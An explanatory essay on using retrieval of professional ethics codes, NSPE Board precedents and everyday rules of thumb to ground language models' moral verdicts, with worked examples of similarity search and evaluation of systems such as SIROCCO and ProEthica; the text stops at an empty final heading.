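# Retrieving ethical codes, precedent cases and guidance to ground the moral judgments of language models

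## What does it mean to ground a moral judgment in retrieved text?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. What it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, and no answer is based on a particular document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate program searches a store of texts, the corpus, for the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, Zhang traces the design to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and his team at Meta AI.

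Most RAG systems retrieve facts. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, use the name "normative RAG" for systems whose corpus holds moral rules. Other corpora for moral questions hold professional codes, the rulings of ethics boards or legal doctrine. If someone asks when a bridge opened, a good passage contains the date, and the model only has to copy it. But a clause of a professional code contains a general duty, so a person or program still has to decide whether the duty covers the case at hand and whether another duty outweighs it. Grounding a moral judgment therefore takes both a text with some claim to authority and an argument from that text to the case, and retrieval supplies only the text.

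### An engineer with a secret

We will use one example throughout. The owner of an old apartment building wants to sell it and hires an engineer to inspect it, under a contract that makes the findings confidential. During the job the engineer learns of a defect that could injure the tenants. The owner does not intend to repair it. Should the engineer tell the authorities?

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, publishes a code of ethics. It also publishes a long series of opinions in which its Board of Ethical Review, a panel of engineers, applies the code to particular cases.

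Clause III.4 of NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* forbids engineers to disclose confidential information about a client's business affairs without consent. Clause II.1.c forbids them to reveal "facts, data, or information" without the client's consent, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, clause II.1.a requires the engineer to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

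### From corpus to verdict

Software first splits the corpus into passages, or "chunks", often a paragraph each, though the natural unit in an ethical code is a clause. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. In commercial products the list can contain well over a thousand numbers, according to Zhang. The same model then converts the description of the new case into an embedding.

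Next comes the comparison. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats each list as an arrow in space:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where each length is the square root of the sum of the arrow's squared numbers. The result lies between -1 and 1. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction. Zhang calls such vectors "identical", which is slightly too strong, since one may be longer than the other. A score of 0 means the arrows are at right angles, and systems treat such texts as unrelated.

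A toy corpus contains three passages: clause II.1.c, clause II.1.a, and a summary of the Board's Case 82-2. In that case, an engineer inspected a house for a prospective buyer and sent a copy of the report to the seller's estate agent, and the Board found that he had breached his client's confidentiality. In this example, the embedding of the apartment case is (2, 2, 1), an arrow of length 3. The numbers are invented, and real embeddings have far more components.

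| Passage | Invented embedding | Top line | Bottom line | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 82-2 (house inspection) | (6, 3, 2) | 20 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.95 |
| Clause II.1.c (do not reveal, with exception) | (4, 0, 3) | 11 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.73 |
| Clause II.1.a (notify if life is in danger) | (0, 3, 4) | 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.67 |

Doubling every number in a row leaves its score unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Engineers prefer the angle to plain distance because a ten-word statement of a rule and a five-hundred-word explanation of it can then get similar scores.

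The system then keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where the designer chooses k. With k = 2, the model would receive an opinion and a clause that both favour confidentiality. The clause has an exception for whatever the code requires, but the clause that could trigger that exception ranked third, so the model would not receive it. The designer can also set a minimum score. Zhang's example is 0.8, which would let through only Case 82-2 in this toy corpus.

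Finally, the system builds a prompt from the case, the selected passages and some instructions. Under Zhang's sample instructions, the model must answer only from the excerpts and admit when they do not contain the answer. The model then returns a verdict, ideally with a citation for each step. Han and colleagues write this last stage as $\hat{y}=h(s,R_k(s))$, where $s$ is the story, $R_k(s)$ the k rules retrieved for it, $h$ the language model and $\hat{y}$ its answer. A passage ranked k + 1 therefore has no more influence on the answer than one that is not in the corpus.

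### Which earlier case?

A real archive contains a much better precedent than Case 82-2 in NSPE's Case 89-7, *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989). Engineer A examined a 60-year-old occupied apartment building that his client planned to sell "as is". Their agreement required him to keep his report confidential. He found the structure sound, but the client then told him in confidence that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes. Engineer A was neither an electrical nor a mechanical engineer, but he realised that the deficiencies could injure the occupants and told the client so. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his report and told no third party. The Board held that he acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities.

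The Board reached this conclusion by drawing on a precedent and reading two clauses together, rather than by looking up a single clause. Clause III.4, the Board observed, contains no exception, and the client had plainly given the information in confidence. Clause II.1.c does contain an exception, but the Board's three earlier opinions interpreting it had never spelled out which other parts of the code would release an engineer from silence. The Board therefore turned to Case 84-5, which does not involve confidentiality. In that case, an engineer recommended a full-time representative on a potentially dangerous construction site, but carried on with the work after the client called this too costly. The Board saw the same failing in Engineer A, who "went along" when he had an obligation to go further. It then read II.1.c together with II.1.a and gave priority to safety, which the code requires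 engineers to hold "paramount".

Two details of this reasoning are hard for a similarity search to handle. Case 84-5, the precedent the Board relied on, shares few surface features with the case it helped to decide. Case 82-2 shares many (a dwelling, an inspection, a sale, an aggrieved client) and favours confidentiality, but nobody's safety was at stake in it, since the engineer had found the house in generally good condition, with a few minor items to attend to. The Board also said that "no section of the Code should be read in a vacuum", and a search that cuts a code into clause-sized passages and ranks each one alone comes close to reading them that way.

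The Board faced the problem again a year later in Case 90-5, NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (1990). Tenants were suing their landlord over defects that affected the building's quality of use. The landlord's attorney hired an engineer as an expert witness, and the engineer discovered structural defects that he believed were an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. The attorney told him to keep quiet because of the lawsuit, and he did. The Board held that he should have told the tenants and the public authorities directly. It said Case 82-2 did not govern because the buyer in that case had interests opposed to those of the people who received the report, whereas the Board saw no such conflict between the landlord and his own attorney. Lawyers call this distinguishing, which means setting a precedent aside because the new case differs from it in a way that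 matters.

### What each kind of text can settle

Codes work best when a single clause covers the situation. The NSPE code requires engineers to notify their employers before accepting outside engineering work, so an engineer who secretly took such a job has clearly broken it. A code also has a moral authority that a stranger's opinion lacks. According to McFarland (2012), in *Derived Sources of Ethical Wisdom*, this authority rests on the consensus of a profession's traditions and its most respected members about their duties. But he thinks a code neither can nor should answer every dilemma. The apartment case shows one reason, because the code's clauses conflict there and someone must decide which takes priority.

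Mid-level principles, such as "avoid imposing harm on others", are more general than the clauses of a code and less general than a complete moral theory. They help establish which considerations count in a case, but seldom which should take priority.

A precedent shows which consideration won on one set of facts, but it doesn't establish whether a new case is relevantly similar. McFarland discusses an engineer who objects to delivering flawed air traffic control software, saying it would be like selling a car with defective brakes. A colleague might answer that brakes fail at random and need a costly recall, whereas a software bug fails predictably and can be removed by a routine update. The brake case alone can't settle whether that difference breaks the analogy. Precedents also differ in force. Some courts must follow an earlier decision once they accept that it applies, which makes it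 a binding precedent. NSPE offers its Board's opinions for educational purposes, so they are non-binding guidance.

Legal doctrine consists of the tests and rules that courts have built up through their decisions, such as the "minimum contacts" test American courts use to decide whether they have power over a defendant from another state. Doctrine can do much to settle what a court would hold, but whether the conduct was right is a separate question. In McFarland's view, law represents at best the minimum expectations of a civilised society. Publishing a colleague's unpublished idea as one's own is wrong even where it is legal, and the laws that upheld slavery were unjust. He still finds a general presumption in favour of obeying the law. The engineers' code lifts the duty of confidentiality where law requires disclosure, so a system that answers from the code alone may miss the law it refers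 to.

Another kind of source is the rule of thumb, a one-sentence moral norm such as "You should consult your partner about major decisions". (McFarland uses the phrase more broadly, to include whole sets of tests such as just war theory.) Rules of thumb cover the parts of everyday life that no professional body regulates, such as how people treat friends, family and flatmates. A rule of thumb usually has no issuing authority, commentary or list of exceptions, so it gives a general expectation but little guidance on when that expectation no longer applies. It is also hard to retrieve, because a story about a particular quarrel may share few words with the general rule that someone in it broke.

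### Principles and cases in moral philosophy

Philosophers argued over rules and cases long before anyone considered having a machine retrieve them, and much of the modern argument took place in bioethics.

Principlism is the approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* lists its four principles: autonomy (people direct their own lives), beneficence (promote others' welfare), nonmaleficence (avoid imposing harm) and justice (give each person their due). Beauchamp was a rule-utilitarian and Childress a Christian deontologist, so the framework did not require its users to agree on a moral theory. Each principle is prima facie, meaning it holds unless a weightier one overrides it, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* adds that the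 principles have no fixed ranking. Critics, including Bernard Gert and his co-authors, object that this leaves too much to intuition when principles conflict. Beauchamp and Childress reply that no ranking would hold up over time. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) examines specification, which many principlists use to address the vagueness of abstract principles. They add detail to a principle until it gives guidance in a type of case. A code does something similar when it turns "protect the public" into a duty to notify an authority.

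Casuistry, which Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), begins instead with paradigm cases on which nearly everyone agrees and reasons by analogy to harder ones (Tremblay, *The New Casuistry*, 1999). Toulmin had confidence in the method because he had worked on a US national commission on research with human subjects, whose members disagreed thoroughly about moral theory but agreed on difficult cases with relative ease. In Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, the casuist places a new case in a series of similar ones and uses its similarities to and differences from the paradigm to guide the judgment.

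The disagreement has since narrowed. In their first edition, Beauchamp and Childress seemed to hold that theory justifies principles, principles justify rules, and rules justify verdicts. They later adopted reflective equilibrium, in which people also revise principles in light of their judgments about cases. Moderate casuists accept that principles have force of their own, and only radical casuists treat them as mere summaries of how we respond to cases.

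The objection to radical casuistry that matters most for retrieval is about analogy. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and critics argue that a casuist needs some prior principle to pick out the likenesses that count. Cosine similarity finds likenesses in patterns of language, and nothing in the formula separates morally important ones from trivial ones. Searching a corpus of cases with it therefore only resembles casuistry, unless the model or a person then compares the retrieved cases with the one being judged.

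### What advocates claim for retrieval

Han and colleagues argue that moral standards are too diverse, context-dependent and changeable to train fully into a model's weights, and that repeated retraining is inefficient and may damage a model's general abilities. With retrieval, the operator edits the corpus instead, but keeping a moral corpus current still takes work. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* carries a warning that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. References in later opinions can also be out of date. Case 89-7 cites clause II.1.e, which in 1989 dealt with cooperating with the authorities over alleged violations of the code. In the current code, that duty is in II.1.f, and II.1.e concerns the unlawful practice of engineering. A system that matches the old opinion to the new code by clause number will therefore retrieve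 the wrong duty.

A second claim is that retrieval makes the sources of a verdict visible. This matters in law, where attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing six judicial decisions that did not exist. Zhang holds that the instruction to use only the supplied excerpts creates "a functional audit trail", with every sentence tied to a piece of evidence. He does not test this claim, and it seems too strong. A model may follow the instruction imperfectly. Even when it quotes a genuine clause correctly, it may have reached the same verdict without it, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on the same code. A reader can usefully check that the clause exists and judge whether it supports the conclusion, but cannot tell from the citation alone whether the clause produced the conclusion.

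The remaining claim is that retrieval can adapt a model's advice to local norms. Han and colleagues cite evidence that language models lean towards Western values and fit other cultures' expectations poorly. Two hospitals in different countries could, in principle, use the same model with different corpora and each get advice that fits its own community. This would require someone to write down each community's norms fairly, and the model to follow them even where they conflict with its training.

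## How are relevant precedents found in a professional ethics archive?

The Board of Ethical Review has published opinions since 1958, and NSPE's *Easy Access to Everything Ethics* (2020) counts more than 600. Engineers can search them online by year, keyword, code section and 42 subject areas. These filters work well for someone who already knows what a case is about. In the apartment example, an engineer worried about breaking a promise of secrecy would probably look under confidentiality and clause II.1.c. But when the Board decided its own apartment case, 89-7, it relied on Case 84-5, which concerns a construction site and a client who would not pay for supervision. An engineer would look there only after realising that the problem was one of public safety, by which point they would have done most of the difficult reasoning.

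Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley began building programs for this kind of reasoning at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber, at Drexel University, have been publishing work on a successor since 2025. The main difference is that McLaren and Ashley needed people to translate each case into a formal description by hand, whereas Rauch and Weber have a language model do it and a person check the result.

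### Comparing two cases

Before search, McLaren and Ashley took on the smaller problem of comparing two cases. Their program, Truth-Teller, lists the morally relevant similarities and differences between them. The cases were short dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and none came from NSPE. The method is still relevant because any search for precedents needs some way to judge whether two cases are alike.

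McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, drew on the revival of casuistry in medical ethics, particularly a procedure that the ethicist Carson Strong set out in 1988. Someone using Strong's procedure identifies the principles and duties at stake, lists the possible actions, and works out the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each action, they then find a paradigm case in which it would be justified, and ask which paradigm is closest to the new case. Truth-Teller makes only the kind of comparison needed for the last step.

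In one pair of cases, Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction that Victor has never handled. Should he admit his inexperience? Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit. Should he ignore it?

Because the program cannot read these stories, a person first encodes each one as a network of the people involved, their relationships (chosen from about 80 types), the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Every reason falls under one of four general headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The encoding also records how critical the consequences are, whether each reason is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it.

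Truth-Teller then works in four phases. It first aligns the reasons in the two cases. Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience and Terry's reason to uphold the rules of the game seem to have little in common, but the program pairs them because both fall under fairness. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

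The second phase compares the strength of the paired reasons. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it does better on at least one other quality and worse on none.

| Quality | Victor: disclose inexperience | Terry: uphold the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | average | average |
| Trust expected | high | average |
| Duty expected | high | average |
| Supported by a principle | yes | yes |
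| Altruistic | yes | yes |

Victor's reason is stronger on trust and duty and weaker on nothing, so the program counts it as stronger overall. In the third phase the program selects the points worth presenting, and in the fourth it turns them into English. The finished text contains arguments for each man having the stronger basis for honesty, but no verdict on what either should do. The argument for Victor is that a client places special trust in a lawyer. The arguments for Terry are that children are watching, that the advantage of keeping quiet is probably small, and that his motives are unselfish, while Victor partly hopes to earn goodwill.

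Truth-Teller selects its points according to the kind of pair it is comparing. McLaren and Ashley paired Victor's dilemma with Josh's. A fugitive murderer has asked Josh where the murderer's last surviving ex-wife lives. Truth-Teller classed the two dilemmas as difficult to compare because only Josh's decision could lead to a death. It then listed the reasons in each without arguing which man had the better case for telling the truth.

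The similarity search in the apartment example had no comparable step, so Case 82-2, the house inspection, could rank first because of surface features. If someone had encoded both cases for Truth-Teller, the danger to the tenants would probably have mattered most in the comparison.

Five professional ethicists graded twenty of the program's comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, mixed with two that a medical ethics student and a law professor had written. The ethicists knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which or how many. They graded each text from 1 to 10 on three qualities. Later they graded, as a set, five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases.

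| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five by Truth-Teller, all on Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's twenty texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three qualities. That is a fair result for 1995, but two human texts are far too few for a comparison with people, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. Strong, whose procedure had inspired the program, was also one of the five graders. Several graders complained that the program's texts never discussed what would follow if the facts were different. Some also doubted its more abstract matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same reason because both produce a benefit.

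### SIROCCO and the meaning of a principle

A comparison helps only once someone has picked the right case to compare with. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes a program that addresses this problem using NSPE's opinions. SIROCCO, short for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes, retrieves decided cases and code provisions to help engineers and students analyse a new case.

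SIROCCO depends on the distinction between intensional and extensional definitions. An intensional definition states a condition that anyone can use to work out whether a new item belongs, such as that an even number is a whole number divisible by two. An extensional definition lists members, such as 2, 4 and 6. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that ethical principles are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define intensionally well enough for people to deduce answers from them. For example, "Hold public safety paramount" doesn't specify how much danger requires an engineer to act, or what the engineer must do.

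The Board answers such questions one case at a time. Whenever it explains a decision, it links a principle to particular facts. In Case 84-5, it linked safety to an engineer who kept working after the client rejected a precaution as too costly. It linked safety to a client's confidential admission about faulty wiring and machinery in Case 89-7, and to an attorney's order to keep structural defects quiet in Case 90-5. A principle that gets its meaning from links like these is extensionally defined. Its meaning can extend beyond what the wording of the code suggests. Clause II.1.a covers cases where someone overrules an engineer's judgment, yet in Case 89-7 the Board applied it to an engineer who was not qualified to judge the electrical system.

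To make these links available to a program, McLaren and Ashley designed a limited formal language that represents each ethics case as a detailed chronology of facts. A simplified version of Case 89-7 might read: client hires engineer; engineer agrees to confidentiality; client reveals a danger; engineer tells no authority. The archive also records which clauses the Board applied to which facts, and which earlier cases it cited. When a new case has similar facts, SIROCCO can use these records to predict which clauses and precedents are relevant.

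This could solve the problem of the apartment example, whose facts resemble those of Case 89-7. In that case the Board applied clause II.1.a and cited Case 84-5. A program that follows those links can reach Case 84-5, the construction-site case, even though it shares hardly any wording with the new one. But the method needs an earlier opinion to follow, and when the Board decided Case 89-7 in 1989, it had none linking a confidential inspection to a construction site. An extensional definition therefore helps least with the first case of a new kind, when a committee most needs help.

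McLaren tested the idea by comparing SIROCCO with a version of itself that ignored the links between principles and facts (an ablation). The complete version predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately. SIROCCO also did better than a full-text retrieval program, which had no such links.

The ablation is the more convincing of the two tests. Its two versions differed only in the links, so the gain must have come from them. The comparison with full-text search doesn't isolate the links' effect as well, because SIROCCO also benefited from people reading each case and translating it into the program's language. An organisation that wanted the same advantage would have to pay people to do this for its existing cases and for each new one.

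People may also translate the same case differently. One person might record that the client "revealed a danger" and another that the client "mentioned a code violation", and a program that compares formal descriptions could then retrieve different precedents. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to make the descriptions more consistent, and ran an experiment to test how much small changes in a description affected the first phase of retrieval.

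### Why the early programs gave advice

Neither Truth-Teller nor SIROCCO decided cases, and McLaren's chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) explains why a program that did would be hard to build. Ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and every candidate needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a computer can use it. The beliefs people bring to moral decisions vary widely, are often tied to religion, and are not fully understood.

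A program that ruled on cases would have to solve all of these problems. One that only retrieves a clause and three old opinions can leave them to the engineer, and its mistakes do less damage because the engineer can ignore a precedent that seems irrelevant. Retrieving cases without ruling on them also suits another use the researchers had in mind, an automated tutor for ethics students, because students learn more from comparing cases than from receiving a verdict.

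Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and a co-author took a different approach with MedEthEx, a prototype adviser on medical ethics they presented in 2006. The Andersons' project site, *Machine Ethics*, describes their general method. They collect cases on which people agree about the right action, then identify the ethically relevant features of those cases and the corresponding duties. Next, they derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build it into a system that uses it to choose an action and defend the choice.

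Both methods learn from decided cases, but the Andersons try to turn the cases into an intensional definition. In engineering, their method might produce the principle that a serious danger to life outweighs a client's right to confidentiality. A program could apply that principle directly to the apartment building. But the principle would omit details of the original cases, such as whether the engineer had told the client first, unless the designers had included them as relevant features. SIROCCO keeps the cases and leaves its user to weigh the competing obligations.

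Stating a principle lets people examine it and object to it. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe how trying to build ethical machines advanced their own understanding of ethics. The contrast with SIROCCO is more about method than ambition. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, describes both programs as designed to aid human decisions, not to reach judgments of their own.

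### A language model reads the opinions

Rauch's paper introduced ProEthica, which he presents as an aid to professional judgment and not a replacement for it. It uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things found in a field and the relations between them. The 2025 version searched for precedents using both embeddings and this vocabulary. It also encoded professional norms as constraints for checking the language model's answers, and organised the checking by the legal scheme of facts, issues, rules, analysis and conclusion. Rauch reports that the results agreed better with professional standards than those of an ordinary language model, but he gives no figures, so this claim is weak evidence.

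*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a fuller version that represents each case with nine components. A role, such as engineer, generates abstract principles, which lead to concrete obligations. States describe the situation, and resources describe the knowledge available in it. Events prompt the actions professionals take, while capabilities and constraints specify what they can and cannot do.

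The language model fills in the components in three passes, each building on the one before. The first covers the situation, the second the norms, and the third the events and their order. In each pass, the model receives definitions from the ontology and its output has to match them, a method called ontology-constrained extraction. Without this constraint, a model might call the same duty a "principle" in one case and a "requirement" in the next, and a search would miss the connection. The model can also propose concepts that the ontology lacks, but a person has to review them.

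Rauch and Weber demonstrate the process on the Board's Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The table gives the number of items in each component and one of their examples.

| Pass | Component | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| 1 | States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| 1 | Resources | 29 | Clause II.1.a of the NSPE code |
| 2 | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
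| 2 | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| 2 | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| 2 | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| 3 | Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| 3 | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

That makes 133 items, although Rauch and Weber give the total as 134. The third pass also produced twelve relations in time, such as the client's request coming before the engineer's decision, and six causal chains, such as a lack of competence leading to a broken obligation.

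Eighteen principles, eighteen obligations and eighteen constraints are a lot of detail for one opinion, and they may well include the same duty in several forms. In this case, the principle of holding safety paramount, the obligation to verify designs and the constraint against certifying work beyond one's competence all lead to nearly the same complaint about the engineer. If the duplicates follow no fixed pattern, they could make two cases look more alike, or less alike, than they are.

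A person reviewed the output after each of the three passes, and in total edited five definitions, approved three new classes of concept and adjusted one causal chain. So few changes to 133 items may mean that the model did well, or that nobody can check that many items with much care. The new classes matter most because they join the shared vocabulary, and the model will use them when it processes later cases.

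Once the components are in place, the program analyses the case as a whole. For Case 24-2, it found two tensions between principles, including efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including delivering on time against validating the work. It identified six actions the engineer took and five alternatives the engineer did not pursue, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. It also classified the case's pattern as a violation of the boundary of AI competence. The reviewer could adjust the tensions and had to approve the classification before the program stored it.

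The last phase turns the analysis into an interactive page with a timeline, profiles of four participants, decision points, and links to the relevant provisions of the code. The page also compares the case with 23 similar precedents. Rauch and Weber show that the program can produce such a list, but they do not check in the demonstration whether these are the right precedents.

Case 24-2 is also easier to analyse than a case that a committee would bring to the program, because the Board had already decided it. The text contained the Board's questions, analysis and conclusions as well as the facts, and some of the items resemble conclusions more than facts. For example, "lacks competence" is a judgment about the engineer, and the causal chain from incompetence to a broken obligation is close to a verdict. With a new case, the model would have to make those judgments without the Board's analysis.

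### Searching one component at a time

Rauch and Weber (2027) argue in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* that ordinary text search is unlikely to find complex ethical relationships between cases, and that a single embedding score doesn't show which aspects of two cases are related. ProEthica therefore measures similarity using a separate embedding for each of the nine components. Users can look for cases with the same principles, similar roles or different actions, or for any combination of components.

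Suppose a committee is about to decide Case 89-7 and searches for precedents using four of the components. The scores below are invented.

| Component | Case 82-2 (house inspection) | Case 84-5 (construction site) |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| States | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Principles | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Actions | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Case 84-5 now ranks first. In both 89-7 and 84-5 an engineer tolerated a danger to others, while the engineer in 82-2 disclosed a report he should have kept private. The committee can also tell where each score came from. If it considers the roles irrelevant, it can leave them out and compare the cases again.

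As with casuistry, someone still has to choose which similarities between cases count. ProEthica's designers make part of that choice when they fix the nine components, and the language model makes another part when it fills them in. If the model recorded confidentiality among the principles in Case 89-7 but missed public safety, the principle scores in the table could easily be reversed. The search would then return the wrong precedent, with a clear explanation of how it was selected. The difficult moral reading now happens before the search, which is a good reason to have a person check the components first.

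### How well does it work?

Rauch and Weber tested the search on 119 of the Board's cases. They treated the precedents cited by the Board as the correct answers and measured how often the program found them. Their structured methods found them 3 to 8 times as often as random choice, and did better than a baseline that embeds sections of an opinion as plain text. Beating the baseline is more important than beating random choice, because the baseline is close to the ordinary retrieval in the apartment example.

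A multiple of chance can sound more impressive than it is. The usual measure of retrieval is Recall@k, the share of questions for which the correct text is among the first k retrieved. Where a case cites several precedents, one can count the share of those precedents instead. If a program picks k cases at random from N candidates, each cited precedent has a chance of k/N of being among them. The random baseline is therefore

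$$\text{Recall@}k_{\text{random}}=\frac{k}{N}$$

Suppose that the test used this measure and that each case's candidates were the other 118. The multiples would then translate as follows.

| Cases retrieved (k) | Random recall | 3 times random | 8 times random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 13% | 34% |
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 68% |
| 20 | 17% | 51% | impossible (over 100%) |

A committee that reads ten retrieved cases would be well served at 68% recall. At 25%, it would miss three of every four precedents the Board cited and could not safely rely on the list. The same multiple of random recall can also correspond to very different levels of recall, depending on how many cases the program returns. On these assumptions, recall cannot be eight times random once the program returns more than 14 cases, so the highest multiple must come from a fairly short list.

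Recall also depends on the size of the collection. The full archive has more than 600 opinions, about five times the 119 cases in the test. Random recall with ten results would fall to less than 2%, and even eight times that is only about 13%. The multiple might rise in a larger archive because random recall is so low there, but the test is too small to establish this.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. The Board can cite only opinions that already exist, so if the candidates include later ones, a program could beat random choice just by ignoring them. For a case in the middle of the series, this would double its chances of picking a cited opinion. Engineers can already narrow the search with NSPE's subject areas and code sections, so a comparison with someone using those filters would show more clearly what the nine components add.

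The parts of an opinion that the program reads also matter. The Board's discussion section often names the precedents and explains which principles connect them to the new case. If the language model extracts principles from that discussion, the search begins with some of the Board's own reasoning. A realistic test would give the program only the facts, because that is all a committee has when it starts a new case.

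Rauch's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports a second study in which evaluators trained in engineering judged the five linked views that ProEthica produces for a case and found each one helpful. This is encouraging, and the evaluators were closer to the intended users than the ethicists who graded Truth-Teller. But people can find a display helpful and still make the same decision they would have made without it. Researchers could test whether ProEthica improves decisions by giving one group of engineers the tool and another group only NSPE's search page, then having both decide cases whose outcomes they do not know.

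### What does a citation prove?

Both the 119-case test and the dissertation treat the Board's citations as the correct answers. This is sensible because the citations come from experts deciding real questions, and nobody has to pay a new panel to label hundreds of cases. But a citation only shows that the Board considered an earlier case worth discussing.

In Case 90-5, for example, the Board discussed Case 82-2 only to distinguish it. A program that retrieves Case 82-2 for that dispute gets full credit on the test because the Board discussed it, but a language model that followed Case 82-2 would reach the opposite verdict to the Board's. High recall therefore shows that a program agrees with the Board about which cases are relevant. A different kind of test is needed to show whether a precedent can also settle a model's verdict.

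The measure can also be too strict. According to Rauch and Weber, finding precedents in the growing archive is still mostly manual work, so the Board's members may well overlook useful ones. If ProEthica found a precedent they had missed, the test would count it as an error, even though a committee would want the tool to find such cases. A panel of engineers could correct for this by reading the uncited cases near the top of the list and marking those the Board could reasonably have used. This would also make the results depend less on the Board's outlook, since a program scored only on citations does best by favoring the kinds of cases the Board tends to cite.

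Even a perfect list of precedents does not decide the case. For the apartment building, it would probably include Cases 82-2, 84-5, 89-7 and 90-5. Case 82-2 favours silence and the other three favour safety, but counting them is not enough. When the Board decided Case 89-7, it had only the first two, one on each side, and it chose safety. The engineer, or a language model in the engineer's place, still has to notice that only the house inspection in Case 82-2 put nobody at risk.

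## How is a story matched to a general rule, and does the match improve the verdict?

An engineer who searches NSPE's archive compares one case with another, and both describe people, events and a decision. There is no such archive for most everyday quarrels, so someone who wonders whether they treated a flatmate unfairly has only general rules to consult.

### Where rules of thumb come from

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) introduced the rule of thumb as a unit for studying everyday morality with language models. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from an advice column, a corpus of short stories and two Reddit forums. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, producing 292,000 rules averaging about ten words each. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, make sense without the situation, and apply to more than one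 case. A rule against selfishness was acceptable, but a rule against refusing to share macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific.

Social Chemistry 101 pairs the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" with four rules: it is unacceptable to injure a person, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. Two of these concern the person who threw the punch and two concern the thief, and the collection does not rank them. Forbes and colleagues wanted to record what people believe about conduct, not to prescribe it, and they limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America. They used the rules to train models that write new ones, and the idea of searching for an existing rule that fits a new story came later.

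### Why ordinary search struggles

In one story that Han and colleagues use, the narrator's partner secretly arranges with the narrator's boss for the narrator to take leave for an overseas holiday, and the narrator refuses to go. The matching rule is that you should consult your partner about major decisions that affect you both. The story and the rule share no important words, since the story is about a boss, a secret and a holiday, and the rule is about consulting and deciding. It is much easier to match a question about when a bridge opened to the passage that answers it, because both name the bridge.

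Embeddings help match a story to a rule, but the embedding of a long story reflects everything in it, including details such as a holiday, and most of that has nothing to do with why someone was wrong. A good story may also leave its moral unstated. For *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset of short narratives, crowd workers wrote each story around a given norm and were instructed not to copy the norm into it.

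Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. In their example, annotators labelled both kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed as subversion of authority, though the two descriptions have almost nothing in common. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to assign such labels. It learned its training examples well but did much worse on new ones, which they attribute to the gap between similarity of language and similarity of moral point. The same gap is a problem for search by embedding.

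### Rewriting both texts

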